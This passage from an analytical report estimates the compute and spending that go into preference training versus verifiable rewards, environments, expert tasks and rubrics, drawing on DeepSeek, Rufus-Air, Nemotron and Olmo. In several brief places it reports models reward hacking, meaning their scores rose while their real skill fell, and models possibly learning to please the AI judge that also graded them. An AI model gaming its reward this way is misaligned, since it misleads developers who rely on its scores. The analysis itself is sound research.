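These figures give a rough upper limit on the compute used for preference training. If R1's entire 41,000 GPU-hours went to the last stage, every step used the same amount of compute, and the final 400 steps trained only on preferences, then preference training used about 9,600 GPU-hours. That is 7% of the 147,000 hours for the whole project, and equal to 0.4% of the hours used for pretraining. The real figure was almost certainly lower, because the 41,000 hours also covered an earlier stage of reinforcement learning, and the final 400 steps mixed general requests with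 reasoning problems. Human comparisons accounted for even less, because an AI model made the comparisons behind R1's helpfulness reward.

DeepSeek stopped at 400 steps because it found that longer training on the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. Rewards from programs stayed reliable for much longer, and R1-Zero trained on them for more than 8,000 steps. For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek had people help prepare examples for the model to imitate and limited reinforcement learning to "hundreds of steps".

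So the share is small partly because DeepSeek could trust its reward model for only a limited time. A company in the same position with ten times as many GPUs would put most of the extra computing into checkable problems, because more preference training would make its language model worse.

Outsiders can't make such an estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek merged training on reasoning, agent tasks and "human alignment" into a single stage lasting thousands of steps. Programs scored the reasoning and agent tasks, and a generative reward model graded general requests against a rubric for each prompt. DeepSeek reports the number of agent tasks (more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts) but not the number of general requests, so the share of the growth since R1 that went to each is unknown outside the company.

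### Why long answers shrink the preference share

Most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into writing answers and then training on them. A first approximation to its size is

tokens = prompts × answers per prompt × tokens per answer × passes over the prompts

Chat requests score low on several of these factors. Among the examples that DeepSeek trained R1 to imitate, general ones averaged 1,420 tokens, mathematics 6,094 and code 7,436. Hard problems also need more attempts. The usual algorithms compare several answers to the same prompt, so the reward provides no training signal when all of the answers fail or all succeed. If a model solves a problem one time in 16, four attempts will usually all fail.

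The following estimate uses invented but realistic numbers, with one pass over each set of prompts.

| Type of task | Prompts | Answers per prompt | Tokens per answer | Total tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat, with a preference reward | 50,000 | 5 | 1,500 | 0.4 billion |
| Mathematics and code, with checks | 50,000 | 16 | 15,000 | 12 billion |
| Agent tasks, with checks | 5,000 | 32 | 60,000 | 9.6 billion |

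Chat requests make up 48% of the prompts but only 1.7% of the tokens. They would have made up half of both the prompts and the tokens if the developer had not yet started on agent tasks and the model had made five attempts at each mathematics and code problem, with answers as short as its chat answers.

Training repeatedly on the same prompts widens the gap in computing between reinforcement learning and DPO. Ai2 spent an additional 113,000 GPU-hours on "extra epochs" of reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think, meaning more passes over prompts it already had. Computing for that stage rose steeply, while the number of distinct prompts and the earlier DPO stage stayed the same.

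Tokens are an imperfect measure of computing. A token late in a long document usually takes more computing to process than one near the beginning, and accounting for this would lower the preference share further. Including the computing used to score answers would raise it, because a generative reward model needs GPUs to write out its reasoning about every answer, while a test suite runs mostly on ordinary processors. With a judge as large as the 235-billion-parameter model NVIDIA built for Nemotron 3 Super, scoring could be a substantial part of the total computing.

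### One pipeline with most of the numbers

Amazon's *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to allowing that estimate for a real model. It describes eight stages of post-training applied to an open pretrained model from Z.ai, beginning with imitation and ending with RLHF. It lists the machines, prompts, answers per prompt and length limit for every stage, but not the GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning stages, so the share that went to RLHF has to be estimated.

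Five of the seven reinforcement learning stages have a stated number of steps. Multiplying out the settings, on the assumption that each step used one batch of prompts, gives these totals:

| Stage | Steps | Prompts | Answers | Most tokens the limits allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 33 | 3,584 | 229,376 | 17.3 billion |
| Instruction following | 90 | 23,040 | 368,640 | 5.9 billion |
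| General agent | 68 | 3,264 | 208,896 | 6.7 billion |
| Search agent | 40 | 1,280 | 20,480 | 2.6 billion |
| RLHF | 29 | 22,272 | 111,360 | 3.3 billion |
| RLHF's share of the five | 11% | 42% | 12% | 9% |

The coding row, for instance, covers 23 steps with 128 prompts each and 10 steps with 64 prompts each. The model wrote 64 answers to every prompt, with a limit of 64,000 tokens that Amazon later raised to 128,000.

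RLHF received 42% of the prompts, the second-largest share, but would have used at most about 9% of the tokens if every answer in every stage had run to its limit. Actual answers were shorter, averaging between 3,600 and 5,400 tokens in the instruction-following stage and between 14,000 and 16,500 in the general agent stage. If coding answers used half their limit, search runs averaged 40,000 tokens, and RLHF answers were about 4,000 tokens long, like those in the instruction-following stage, RLHF's share of the tokens would drop to about 3%.

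Both percentages are too high for the whole pipeline, because they omit two stages that used only checkable rewards. One of these, the reasoning stage, was probably large. In each step the model attempted 1,024 problems, and Amazon kept 256 for training, discarding those that were too easy or never solved. The run lasted at least about 40 steps. Including those steps, and assuming every response reached the length limit, would lower RLHF's share from 9% to about 6%.

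Imitation used more computing than any other stage for which a figure is known. It occupied 64 machines with eight GPUs each for about 13 days, or roughly 160,000 GPU-hours, slightly more than DeepSeek's total for R1 (on different hardware). Amazon then continued from the version saved at step 3,799 of 7,112 because later versions did no better in tests, so nearly half of the computing spent on imitation had no effect on the finished model.

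RLHF ran on eight machines, plus one for the reward model. It would have had to run for more than nine days, or over seven hours for each of its 29 steps, to use even a tenth as much computing as imitation. That seems far too long for 3,840 answers of modest length. RLHF probably took 3% to 6% of the computing for reinforcement learning, and a smaller share of post-training overall.

Chang and colleagues rank rewards by how easily a model can exploit them. They put RLHF last to limit the time the model spends on the riskiest reward, and DeepSeek stopped after 400 steps for much the same reason.

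Amazon spent nothing on human preference data, although the preference stage received 42% of the prompts in the table. It used an existing open reward model and took its RLHF prompts from a public collection of human preferences, but did not train on the choices recorded there.

### The price of a comparison

Lambert estimates that a single human comparison costs about $1 to more than $10, and a label from an AI model less than one cent. These figures are rough and vary with the difficulty of the task and the expertise of the person, but the gap is at least a hundredfold.

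DeepSeek used four AI judgments for each of R1's 66,000 preference pairs. At under a cent each, these would cost less than $2,640 in total. One human judgment per pair would have cost between $66,000 and $660,000, and the full amount would be higher because DeepSeek also judged pairs that it later discarded. DeepSeek put the cost of GPU time for the entire R1 project at $294,000. Human comparisons for one reward model could have added a fifth to that cost or more than tripled it, although preference training took at most 7% of the computing.

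AI labels are cheaper than human labels, which gives developers a strong reason to switch to them regardless of quality. Spending on comparisons can therefore fall because developers are getting the same kind of data for less, even if comparisons are as useful as before.

Rubrics can be cheap as well. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) spent about $1,700 using rubric rewards to train an agent that searches for information and writes reports. This covered some 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning and $180 of calls to commercial AI models. The paper estimates that an earlier agent, DR Tulu, cost over $30,000. The new agent matched DR Tulu's average score on three benchmarks after 140 training steps, compared with DR Tulu's 1,900, which the paper attributes to more informative rubrics. The comparison is the paper's own, but it suggests that a better reward can achieve the same result with less computing.

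### Spending on environments and expert tasks

Developers can also buy tasks with money they might once have spent on comparisons. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments to AI developers in January 2026, most of them with fewer than 20 employees. Some of these companies hire programmers to copy the interface of a well-known website, such as a food delivery service, so that a model can practise placing orders. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds.

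At Lambert's prices, the $20,000 cost of one website environment would pay for between 2,000 and 20,000 human comparisons. A hundred websites would cost $2 million. But developers can reuse an environment for later models, whereas comparisons of one model's answers become less useful as newer models write differently. Annual spending on environments may therefore overstate their cost per model.

Environments also cost money to run. Chang and colleagues maintained a service that could hold about 10,000 isolated virtual computers at once, so that Rufus-Air could write and test software without affecting anything else. The service cost around $10,000 a month, on top of the cost of the GPUs. Web searches add a charge per query. Testing a search agent on one benchmark of 1,266 questions took on the order of 100,000 calls to outside services and cost a few hundred dollars.

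Some environments need no new human work. Kourabi and Patel describe a public project that started with 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub and automatically reduced them to 21,336 usable tasks. The programmers who proposed the changes had also written the tests, which the project could use for free. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub for V3.2. Such tasks rely on a great deal of human judgment that is not counted in a developer's data budget.

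In fields like medicine, law and finance, developers more often pay experts to design tasks, write reference solutions and grading rubrics, and sometimes grade answers. They hire these experts through firms such as Surge AI, Mercor and Handshake. According to Kourabi and Patel, people still wrote most rubrics in early 2026, although some companies were trying to automate this.

Kourabi and Patel estimate that Surge's revenue was running at close to $1 billion a year, and that Scale AI, formerly one of the largest suppliers, had revenue of over $1.4 billion in 2024. They also believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and that OpenAI spends more on data overall. These estimates all come from SemiAnalysis, which sells research to people who invest in or work for this industry. The suppliers also benefit if demand appears to be booming.

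Neither revenue figure separates comparisons from tasks, solutions and rubrics, so it is impossible to calculate how preference data's share of spending has changed. According to the reporting, companies now spend heavily on tasks that come with a way to grade them, and they still pay people a great deal for judgment. Kourabi and Patel think Surge also sells to Moonshot and Z.ai. If so, developers whose reports contain little about paid human work may be buying more of it than readers would guess.

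Some human comparisons have also moved from training to testing. For GDPval, a benchmark of more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, OpenAI had experts choose between a model's work and a human professional's. These choices are expensive human preference data, but they would not appear in an account of how a model was rewarded.

### What expert-built tasks added to Nemotron 3.5 Super

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, November 2026) shows in detail what a developer gets when it buys expert tasks. Mehta and Chen, who both work for Surge AI, trained NVIDIA's open model on five of the company's datasets, one at a time. In each run they trained an adapter, a small set of additional parameters, and left the original model unchanged. They then gave the original and the trained version the same tests.

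| Dataset | What the model received | How its work earned a reward | One result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software engineering | A real code repository and an expert's request for a change | It passed every hidden test | SWE-bench Pro V2: 86.9% to 92.1% |
| Complex constraints | A request with many conditions | An AI judge applied an expert's rubric | MultiChallenge: 58.3% to 66.6% |
| Tool use | A job inside a simulated company | An AI judge checked requirements and prohibitions | AutomationBench: 14.8% to 27.5% |
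| Charts | A professional chart and a question | An AI judge compared its answer with an expert's | Chartography: 39.4% to 50.6% |
| Documents | A PDF and a question | An AI judge applied an expert's rubric | GDP.pdf: 10.4% to 24.2% |

The experts did not compare any answers for this training, but set the standard for good ones in advance. For the constraints and documents datasets, the reward was

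reward = (c + 0.5a) / 1.5

where c is the share of criteria that the answer meets, and a is 1 if it meets all of them and 0 otherwise. An answer that meets nine criteria out of ten gets 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6, while one that meets all ten gets 1. The last criterion is thus worth 0.4, six times as much as any of the others. That steep final step was Surge's choice, and it has nothing to do with which answers users prefer.

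Surge sells these datasets, so the results call for some caution. It also built four of the study's twelve main benchmarks, including GDP.pdf, which had the largest gain. GDP.pdf used the same AI judge, with the same instructions, as training did, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy that judge. AutomationBench is stronger evidence because another group built it and a program grades it. The model still gained 12.7 percentage points there, with a 95% interval of 9.3 to 16.2.

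Mehta and Chen also report results that are less favorable to their product. With the coding adapter, the score on SWE-bench Verified, an older test of software repair, fell by 0.5 points, well within the margin of error. When they ran Terminal-Bench 2.1 with different agent software, the adapter's gain shrank from 6.3 points to 1.6, too small to distinguish from chance. The documents adapter completed more AutomationBench tasks than the original model, but it broke at least one rule in 40.0% of tasks, compared with 34.7% for the original.

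The study gives no prices, and Mehta and Chen did not train a version on human comparisons that cost the same amount. It is good evidence that expert tasks can improve a strong model, but it does not show whether they improve one more per dollar than preference data. NVIDIA had also trained Nemotron 3.5 Super with RLHF before Surge began, so the study does not show what the same tasks would achieve without earlier preference training.

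## What happens when a preference stage is added, removed or changed

The best evidence of what a preference stage does comes from testing the same model before and after it. Amazon published such tests for Rufus-Air, whose last stage was RLHF with an open reward model. Other experiments change the reward model, the prompts or the source of the comparisons, and some leave out preference training.

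### Rufus-Air before and after RLHF

Chang and colleagues measured the effect mainly with Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult, open-ended requests from the voting website LMArena. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, compares each answer with one from GPT-4-0314, an early GPT-4 model. The score is the tested model's win rate. Over 29 steps of RLHF, Rufus-Air's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing.

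The two gains are nearly the same size when measured with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a win rate p into a score gap of ln(p / (1 − p)). Rufus-Air moved 0.51 further ahead of GPT-4-0314 on hard prompts and gained 0.58 on it in creative writing. The second gain is more than twice the first in percentage points because a model that already wins 83% of the time has less room to improve. If the judge's choices fit the formula, the finished model would beat its earlier version about 62% of the time on hard prompts and 64% in creative writing.

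Amazon also ran three other tests before and after the RLHF stage. The score on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as word limits, rose from 80.0 to 80.7. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the score fell from 85.0 to 83.75, and on the 2025 edition it stayed at 90.0. Each edition has only 30 problems, so the fall equals less than half a problem.

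Training on web search came directly before RLHF, so the scores at the end of that training also give a rough baseline. Scores on two search benchmarks, BrowseComp and HLE-Verified, barely changed between that point and the finished model. The score on a third, Seal-0, fell from 54.0 to 51.4, though Chang and colleagues do not attribute the drop to any one stage.

Other changes in Rufus-Air's scores provide little evidence about the effect of RLHF. On Multi-Challenge, a test of long conversations, the model scored 55.8 after its instruction-following stage and 65.8 at the end, but three stages of agent training came between that stage and RLHF. Its software repair score fell by 2.2 points over the last two stages, and either stage could have caused the drop.

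### Training on only one kind of reward

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose rewards all came from programs, is the best-known model trained without a preference stage. It became very good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages, such as English and Chinese, in one response. Training did not discourage this, because a correct answer received the same reward whatever language the reasoning was in.

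To make R1's reasoning more readable than R1-Zero's, DeepSeek first had the model imitate readable worked solutions, then added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language, which a program can calculate by counting words. Neither method involves comparing answers, so R1-Zero's poor readability does not mean that it needed human comparisons. R1-Zero is good evidence that a reward for correct answers leaves readability untrained, but weak evidence about what preference data would have added.

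Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, ran nearly the opposite experiment. They trained two small pretrained models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, by reinforcement learning on about 7,500 requests from real chatbot users, with no imitation stage. All of the reward came from a model trained on preferences.

With preference training alone, the Qwen model's average on three chat benchmarks rose from −20.8 to 29.0. (One of the three, WildBench, is scored from −100 to 100.) Alibaba's own chat version of the same model, which had much more elaborate post-training, averaged 23.1. But Alibaba's version scored higher on IFBench, a test of following exact instructions, by 28.2 to 18.0, and on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, by 75.4 to 71.8.

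Bhaskar and colleagues also tested models that had learned to reason from mathematics problems. These scored 10 to 25 points lower on chat and creative writing than the models trained with a preference reward. Skill at checkable problems did not carry over to everyday requests, at least in models of this size.

### Preference rewards for models that reason first

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. R1-Zero learned to do this from checkable rewards, but a preference reward also works. In their main experiments, Bhaskar and colleagues first trained each model to imitate about 6,000 examples of reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward model, Skywork, that scored only the final answer. The table gives the scores before and after this preference stage.

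| Starting model | Average of three chat benchmarks | Creative writing | IFBench | MMLU-Redux |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5 → 35.4 | 75.1 → 80.9 | 17.0 → 15.6 | 61.1 → 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8 → 34.7 | 69.5 → 65.7 | 21.1 → 21.8 | 62.1 → 67.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.4 → 44.0 | 78.7 → 84.3 | 24.8 → 22.1 | 70.6 → 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 21.1 → 39.2 | 71.0 → 75.6 | 21.8 → 20.1 | 60.5 → 71.5 |

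The preference stage added 16 to 25 points in chat, and reasoning before answering added less. Bhaskar and colleagues trained matching models to answer directly, and these scored 3 to 8 points lower than the ones that reasoned first.

Outside chat, the results are mixed. Instruction following fell slightly in three of the four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 11-point gain in knowledge is mostly a recovery from the imitation step, which had lowered its score by 15 points from 75.4.

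This design is stronger than the Rufus-Air comparison because it repeats the same stage on several models and has matched controls. It also shows that the result depends heavily on the reward model. Training the Llama-3.1-8B model in the first row with a weaker reward model, ArmoRM, instead of Skywork gave a chat average of only 14.8, while a newer version of Skywork gave 39.0. A training report that listed all three runs only as "RLHF" would not show this 24-point difference.

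With the newer Skywork as the reward model, the model's MMLU-Redux score fell 13 points during the preference stage, to 47.7. This result, from Bhaskar and colleagues' own table, is evidence against their conclusion that a strong reward model can preserve skills outside chat.

The training algorithm mattered too. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO on the model's own fresh answers raised the chat average from 19.4 to 30.1. Proximal policy optimization, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, raised it to 42.7. GRPO, a newer algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, raised it to 44.0.

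### Damage to instruction following

Preference training can also undo what earlier stages taught. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters that can either reason first or answer immediately. NVIDIA had used both modes during RLHF for the model's predecessor. When the team tried this again, training converged better and some benchmark scores rose slightly, but instruction following got much worse. Later training could not fully restore the gains from checkable instructions, so the team ran RLHF only in the reasoning mode.

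Yang and colleagues describe this loss but give no scores, so its size is unknown. They say that RLHF in the reasoning mode had a negligible effect on instruction following, so the harm came from how they ran the preference stage, not simply from having one.

Interference also happens in the other direction. Yang and colleagues found that training on checkable instructions can lower a model's Arena-Hard score, so they put that training before RLHF, which could then raise the score again. Rufus-Air went through six stages of reinforcement learning before RLHF, including one on instructions, so some of its 14-point gain in creative writing may be the recovery of an ability that earlier training had weakened. Amazon did not track the model's Arena-Hard scores through those stages.

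Rufus-Air's flat scores outside chat also come from a run that Amazon chose after others had gone badly. Chang and colleagues kept the reward model but tried several sets of prompts:

- HH-RLHF, a public collection of mostly short conversations, made the model noticeably worse at coding and at following instructions until the team removed examples with empty or broken responses.
- HelpSteer3, which has more varied and complex requests, raised the reward only slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following declined.
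- Prompts from the instruction-following and agent stages were unsuitable because the reward model could not reliably tell whether an answer met complicated conditions.

The final run used the 75,815 HH-RLHF prompts left after filtering. It is evidence that a preference stage can leave other skills intact, but the failed runs, for which Amazon gives no scores, suggest that this takes some care.

*Nemotron 3 Super* lists better instruction following, robustness and general interaction quality among the aims of its final RLHF stage. Its results table covers only the finished model, which scored 72.6 on IFBench and 73.9 on Arena-Hard v2. Even scores from just before the final stage would not isolate the effect of preference training, because the main reinforcement learning stage had already included some.

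### Pairs from a stronger and a weaker model

Ai2 built Olmo 3's preference pairs without human labels by always marking the answer from the larger model, Alibaba's open Qwen3 32B, as preferred. Ai2 reports consistent gains from all three stages of post-training. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards also improved the model more after DPO than directly after imitation, so part of DPO's benefit appeared only in the next stage.

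Further imitation of Qwen3 32B's answers made Olmo 3 worse, yet the same kind of answer was useful as the preferred half of a pair. The DPO loss helps to explain why:

loss = −log sigmoid(β × [ln(chosen: new probability / old probability) − ln(rejected: new probability / old probability)])

Only the difference between the two logarithms matters. Suppose both answers ramble, but the preferred one catches an arithmetic mistake that the other misses. Training makes rambling more likely through the preferred answer and less likely through the other, so the two effects largely cancel and the model mostly learns to catch the mistake. A model that imitates the preferred answer, with no second answer for comparison, learns the rambling as well. The delta learning hypothesis is that the gap between two answers matters more than the quality of the better one.

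*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) compares two sets of preference pairs for improving a model's reasoning. The first paired correct and incorrect solutions by DeepSeek-R1, after a program had checked which were correct. The second treated every answer from a 7-billion-parameter model as better than one from a 3-billion-parameter model. DPO on either set improved reasoning by a similar amount, although R1 is far stronger than both small models. Training the model to imitate the 7-billion-parameter model's answers made its reasoning worse, while training it to imitate R1's answers improved it.

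*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports weaker results from such pairs, with average gains of 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points in four sets of tests covering instructions, facts, mathematics and code. The average fell by 0.1 points with a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 and the prompts Ai2 had assembled for it. How well the method works probably depends a good deal on which two models supply the answers.

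These experiments show that a developer can get some of the benefits of a preference stage, mostly better reasoning and instruction following, without asking anyone which answer they prefer. A larger model's answers are more often correct, so model size is a reasonable substitute for a human label on a mathematics problem. It is less clearly a substitute when judging how to comfort someone or how long a reply should be.

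### The circularity of chat benchmarks

The chat scores in these experiments all came from AI judges rather than people. Bhaskar and colleagues averaged three benchmarks, Arena-Hard, WildBench and AlpacaEval 2, which each use an AI judge to estimate which answers are better. A reward model makes much the same kind of estimate. If the judge and the reward model both favour, say, long and well-organised answers, training on the reward model will raise the benchmark score whether or not users like the result.

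Preference training sometimes overlaps with the Arena-Hard benchmark. NVIDIA trained the reward model for Nemotron-Cascade 2 partly on votes from LMArena, the website from which Arena-Hard takes its prompts. Amazon trained Rufus-Air on other prompts, but every five steps it checked how the reward model scored the model's answers to Arena-Hard prompts, and it later used the same benchmark to evaluate the model.

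The best model from Bhaskar and colleagues, with 8 billion parameters, beat Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.7 Sonnet on WildBench, by 50.4 to 47.8, and narrowly on AlpacaEval 2. It lost on Arena-Hard, by 22.9 to 39.3, which they attribute to that benchmark's many mathematics and coding questions. The two wins may mean that WildBench and AlpacaEval 2 measure a fairly narrow set of qualities, which a small model can learn quickly from a reward model that rewards similar ones. That seems more likely than a few thousand prompts having produced an excellent conversational model.

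The gains are still informative. Rufus-Air's judge and reward model came from different developers, so the model was not simply learning the judge's biases. Amazon also penalised long answers during RLHF, so added length is less likely to explain the higher win rate. But higher scores are direct evidence only that the preference stage led to answers that another AI model rates more highly. Human ratings of answers from before and after a modern RLHF stage, like those OpenAI collected for InstructGPT, would be much stronger evidence.

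### What a given amount of computing buys

Rufus-Air allows a rough comparison between RLHF and other kinds of reinforcement learning. For each stage, the table shows one or two of the benchmarks it was meant to improve. As with the Arena-Hard scores above, the shift is the change in ln(p / (1 − p)), which makes gains from different starting points easier to compare. The last column shows the upper limit on tokens calculated earlier from Amazon's settings.

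| Stage | Benchmark | Before and after | Shift | Most tokens allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench v6 | 68.6 → 75.9 | 0.37 | 17.3 billion |
| Instruction following | IFBench | 63.8 → 77.8 | 0.69 | 5.9 billion |
| General agent | Tau2-Retail | 74.0 → 83.8 | 0.60 | 6.7 billion |
| Search agent | BrowseComp | 34.2 → 37.2 | 0.13 | 2.6 billion |
| RLHF | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 83.1 → 89.1 | 0.51 | 3.3 billion |
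| RLHF | Arena-Hard, creative writing | 38.6 → 53.0 | 0.58 | 3.3 billion |

RLHF shifted its target about as much as the general agent stage did, and RLHF used half as many tokens. It produced a larger shift than the coding stage with a fifth of that stage's tokens. RLHF's shift per token is the largest in the table, but its lead over instruction following is small and depends on the choice of benchmark. The instruction-following stage produced a shift of 1.03 on Multi-Challenge, which would make the two stages equal in shift per token.

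A preference stage can therefore greatly change how a model answers open-ended requests while using only a small share of the computing. RLHF took perhaps 3% to 6% of the computing for Rufus-Air's reinforcement learning, and it turned a model that lost most creative writing comparisons into one that won slightly more than half. The table does not establish that preference data is a better use of computing in general, because a 0.5 shift in an AI judge's approval is not worth the same as a 0.5 shift in working code, and no formula converts one into the other.

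The effect of RLHF does not grow in proportion to the amount used. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues ran RLHF for longer. The model started at 71.5 on Arena-Hard's hard prompts and 40.6 on creative writing, and reached 81.7 and 68.6 after 100 steps. Another 60 steps raised the creative writing score to 71.2, but the score on hard prompts fell to 80.7. Most of the benefit came early, which fits the short preference stages that Amazon and DeepSeek chose.

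Counting the tokens in a model's answers can also understate how much computing a preference stage requires. In each step of RLHF for Nemotron-Cascade 2, the model generated 16 answers to each of 128 prompts, or 2,048 in total. The reward model then compared every pair of answers to the same prompt, which came to 120 pairs per prompt and 15,360 comparisons per step. It generated written reasoning for each comparison and used 22 billion parameters per token, against 3 billion for the model in training, so the comparisons may well have taken more computing than the answers. Rufus-Air's reward model required much less computing, since it has 8 billion parameters and returns a single number for each answer.

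Distillation makes the accounting harder still. Yang and colleagues started from the same point as in their longer RLHF run and trained a model to match three specialist teachers, one of which had been through RLHF. After 52 steps, the model scored 85.5 on hard prompts and 71.0 on creative writing. At the batch sizes they list, those steps amount to about 27,000 answers, compared with about 328,000 for 160 steps of RLHF. Somebody had to train the RLHF teacher first, so the whole process did not necessarily take less computing. But once a teacher exists, passing on much of what it learned takes very little computing.

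All of these figures come from open models, the largest of which has 106 billion parameters in total and uses 12 billion for each token. The most capable closed models are probably much larger and give better answers before their preference stages begin. The same amount of RLHF could change them less, because fewer obvious faults remain, or more, because a stronger model can learn subtler preferences.

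## Whether rubrics and AI judges still carry human preferences

Developers who use fewer comparisons have often replaced them with rubrics that an AI judge applies. For general requests, for example, DeepSeek used a reward model trained on comparisons in R1 and a separate rubric for each request in V3.2. Whether this is a decline in preference data depends on where the criteria and the judge's standards come from. Some developers train rubric writers and judges to reproduce recorded choices between answers, while others use criteria that an expert wrote before seeing any answers.

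### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal and colleagues give the example of a 50-year-old man with dangerously acidic blood. The model has to say how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer gives 780 milliequivalents (a unit of dose) as the full correction but recommends starting with about 150, because correcting too fast is risky. The rubric has seven criteria, each labelled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. In training, the team turned these labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

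The table applies the weights to two invented answers. Answer A does the calculation and recommends the full 780 mEq. Answer B recommends about 150 mEq and explains the danger of going faster, but shows no working.

| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applies the dose formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
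| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Says that the acidity calls for caution | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids the pitfall of ignoring overcorrection | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Total of weight × mark | 5.3 available | 2.4 | 2.9 |

A's reward is 2.4 / 5.3 = 0.45 and B's is 2.9 / 5.3 = 0.55. Training would favour B only narrowly, even though A's advice is dangerous by the reference answer's standard. Tripling the weight on the recommended dose would widen the gap, giving A 0.33 and B 0.67.

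The reward also depends on how the judge reads the criteria. In full, the fourth criterion requires the steps "before noting the adjusted dose for safety", and A never adjusts the dose. A strict judge would therefore give A no credit for its steps, lowering its reward to 1.7 / 5.3 = 0.32.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version without the weighted sum. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, read the whole rubric and gave each answer a single score from 1 to 10. This version, in which the AI judge decided how much each criterion counted, had the strongest results overall.

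### What experts contribute

Experts can influence a rubric reward by writing the criteria or by writing a reference answer from which an AI model derives the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues compared these methods on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations for which physicians wrote the grading criteria. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 of the prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

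| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| An AI judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| An AI judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| A rubric that an AI model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that an AI model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer, with no rubric, added 7.8 points. AI-written rubrics also improved by 3.9 points when the AI writing them had a reference answer, which made them about as good as human-written ones. An expert who writes one good answer may therefore contribute as much as one who writes a list of criteria. But in Gunjal and colleagues' own medical and science datasets, the reference answers only stand in for expert guidance, and stronger AI models may have written some of them.

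None of the study's baselines is a reward model trained on preferences, so it does not test rubrics against human comparisons. Its main gain, up to 31% on HealthBench, is relative to an AI judge's unaided rating. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which gives rubric training an advantage. GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, is a more independent test, and the relative gain there was up to 7%.

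### Judges that learned from people's choices

A rubric reward can also carry human preferences through its judge. Yang and colleagues describe NVIDIA's judge for Nemotron-Cascade 2, which writes about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, much as a rubric judge might. NVIDIA trained it with the method of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), in which a judge learns by predicting which answer people preferred. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a similar judge trained on HelpSteer3's human comparisons, votes from LMArena and some synthetic safety data, so people may not have made every judgment it learned from.

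The judge for the alignment teacher in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* is harder to classify because it scored separate criteria, like a rubric judge, but was trained on preference data.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, used people's reasons instead of their choices. More than 7,000 annotators had written feedback on individual answers for HelpSteer3, for example that a piece of code would be better with comments on a certain line. An AI model turned the feedback into yes-or-no principles, in this case "includes inline comments: no". The team kept only the principles that annotators agreed on, about 100,000 out of 1.2 million, and trained a reward model to judge whether an answer meets a given principle.

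Three volunteers checked a sample of the principles, and their majority verdict matched the extracted verdict 88.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues also found that reward models trained this way can outperform Bradley-Terry models trained on matched data. Their method doesn't require people to choose between two answers, but it still depends on what thousands of people liked and disliked.

### Rubrics learned from comparisons

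Some researchers train the rubric writer itself on preferences. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, call their method Rubric-ARM. It works in three steps:

1. A rubric writer reads a prompt and lists criteria for a good answer.
2. A judge reads the prompt, the criteria and two answers, and picks one answer.
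3. The pick earns a reward of 1 if it matches the recorded preference and 0 otherwise.

Xu and colleagues use this reward to train the judge and the rubric writer alternately, starting with the judge and keeping one fixed while they train the other. The reward depends only on whether a criterion leads the judge to the recorded choice, not on whether the criterion is true or important. If the raters favoured long answers, for instance, the rubric writer could learn to make thorough coverage a criterion.

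The finished system can label pairs for DPO or supply rewards for reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, the judge compares each new answer with a baseline answer twice, once in each order. An answer gets 1 if it wins both times and 0.5 if it wins once. The judge uses the criteria in these comparisons, but the reward is a count of wins, not a weighted sum.

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, have a model write 16 rubrics for each pair of answers and measure how each one affects a judge's confidence:

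margin = ln(probability of the recorded choice) − ln(probability of the other answer)

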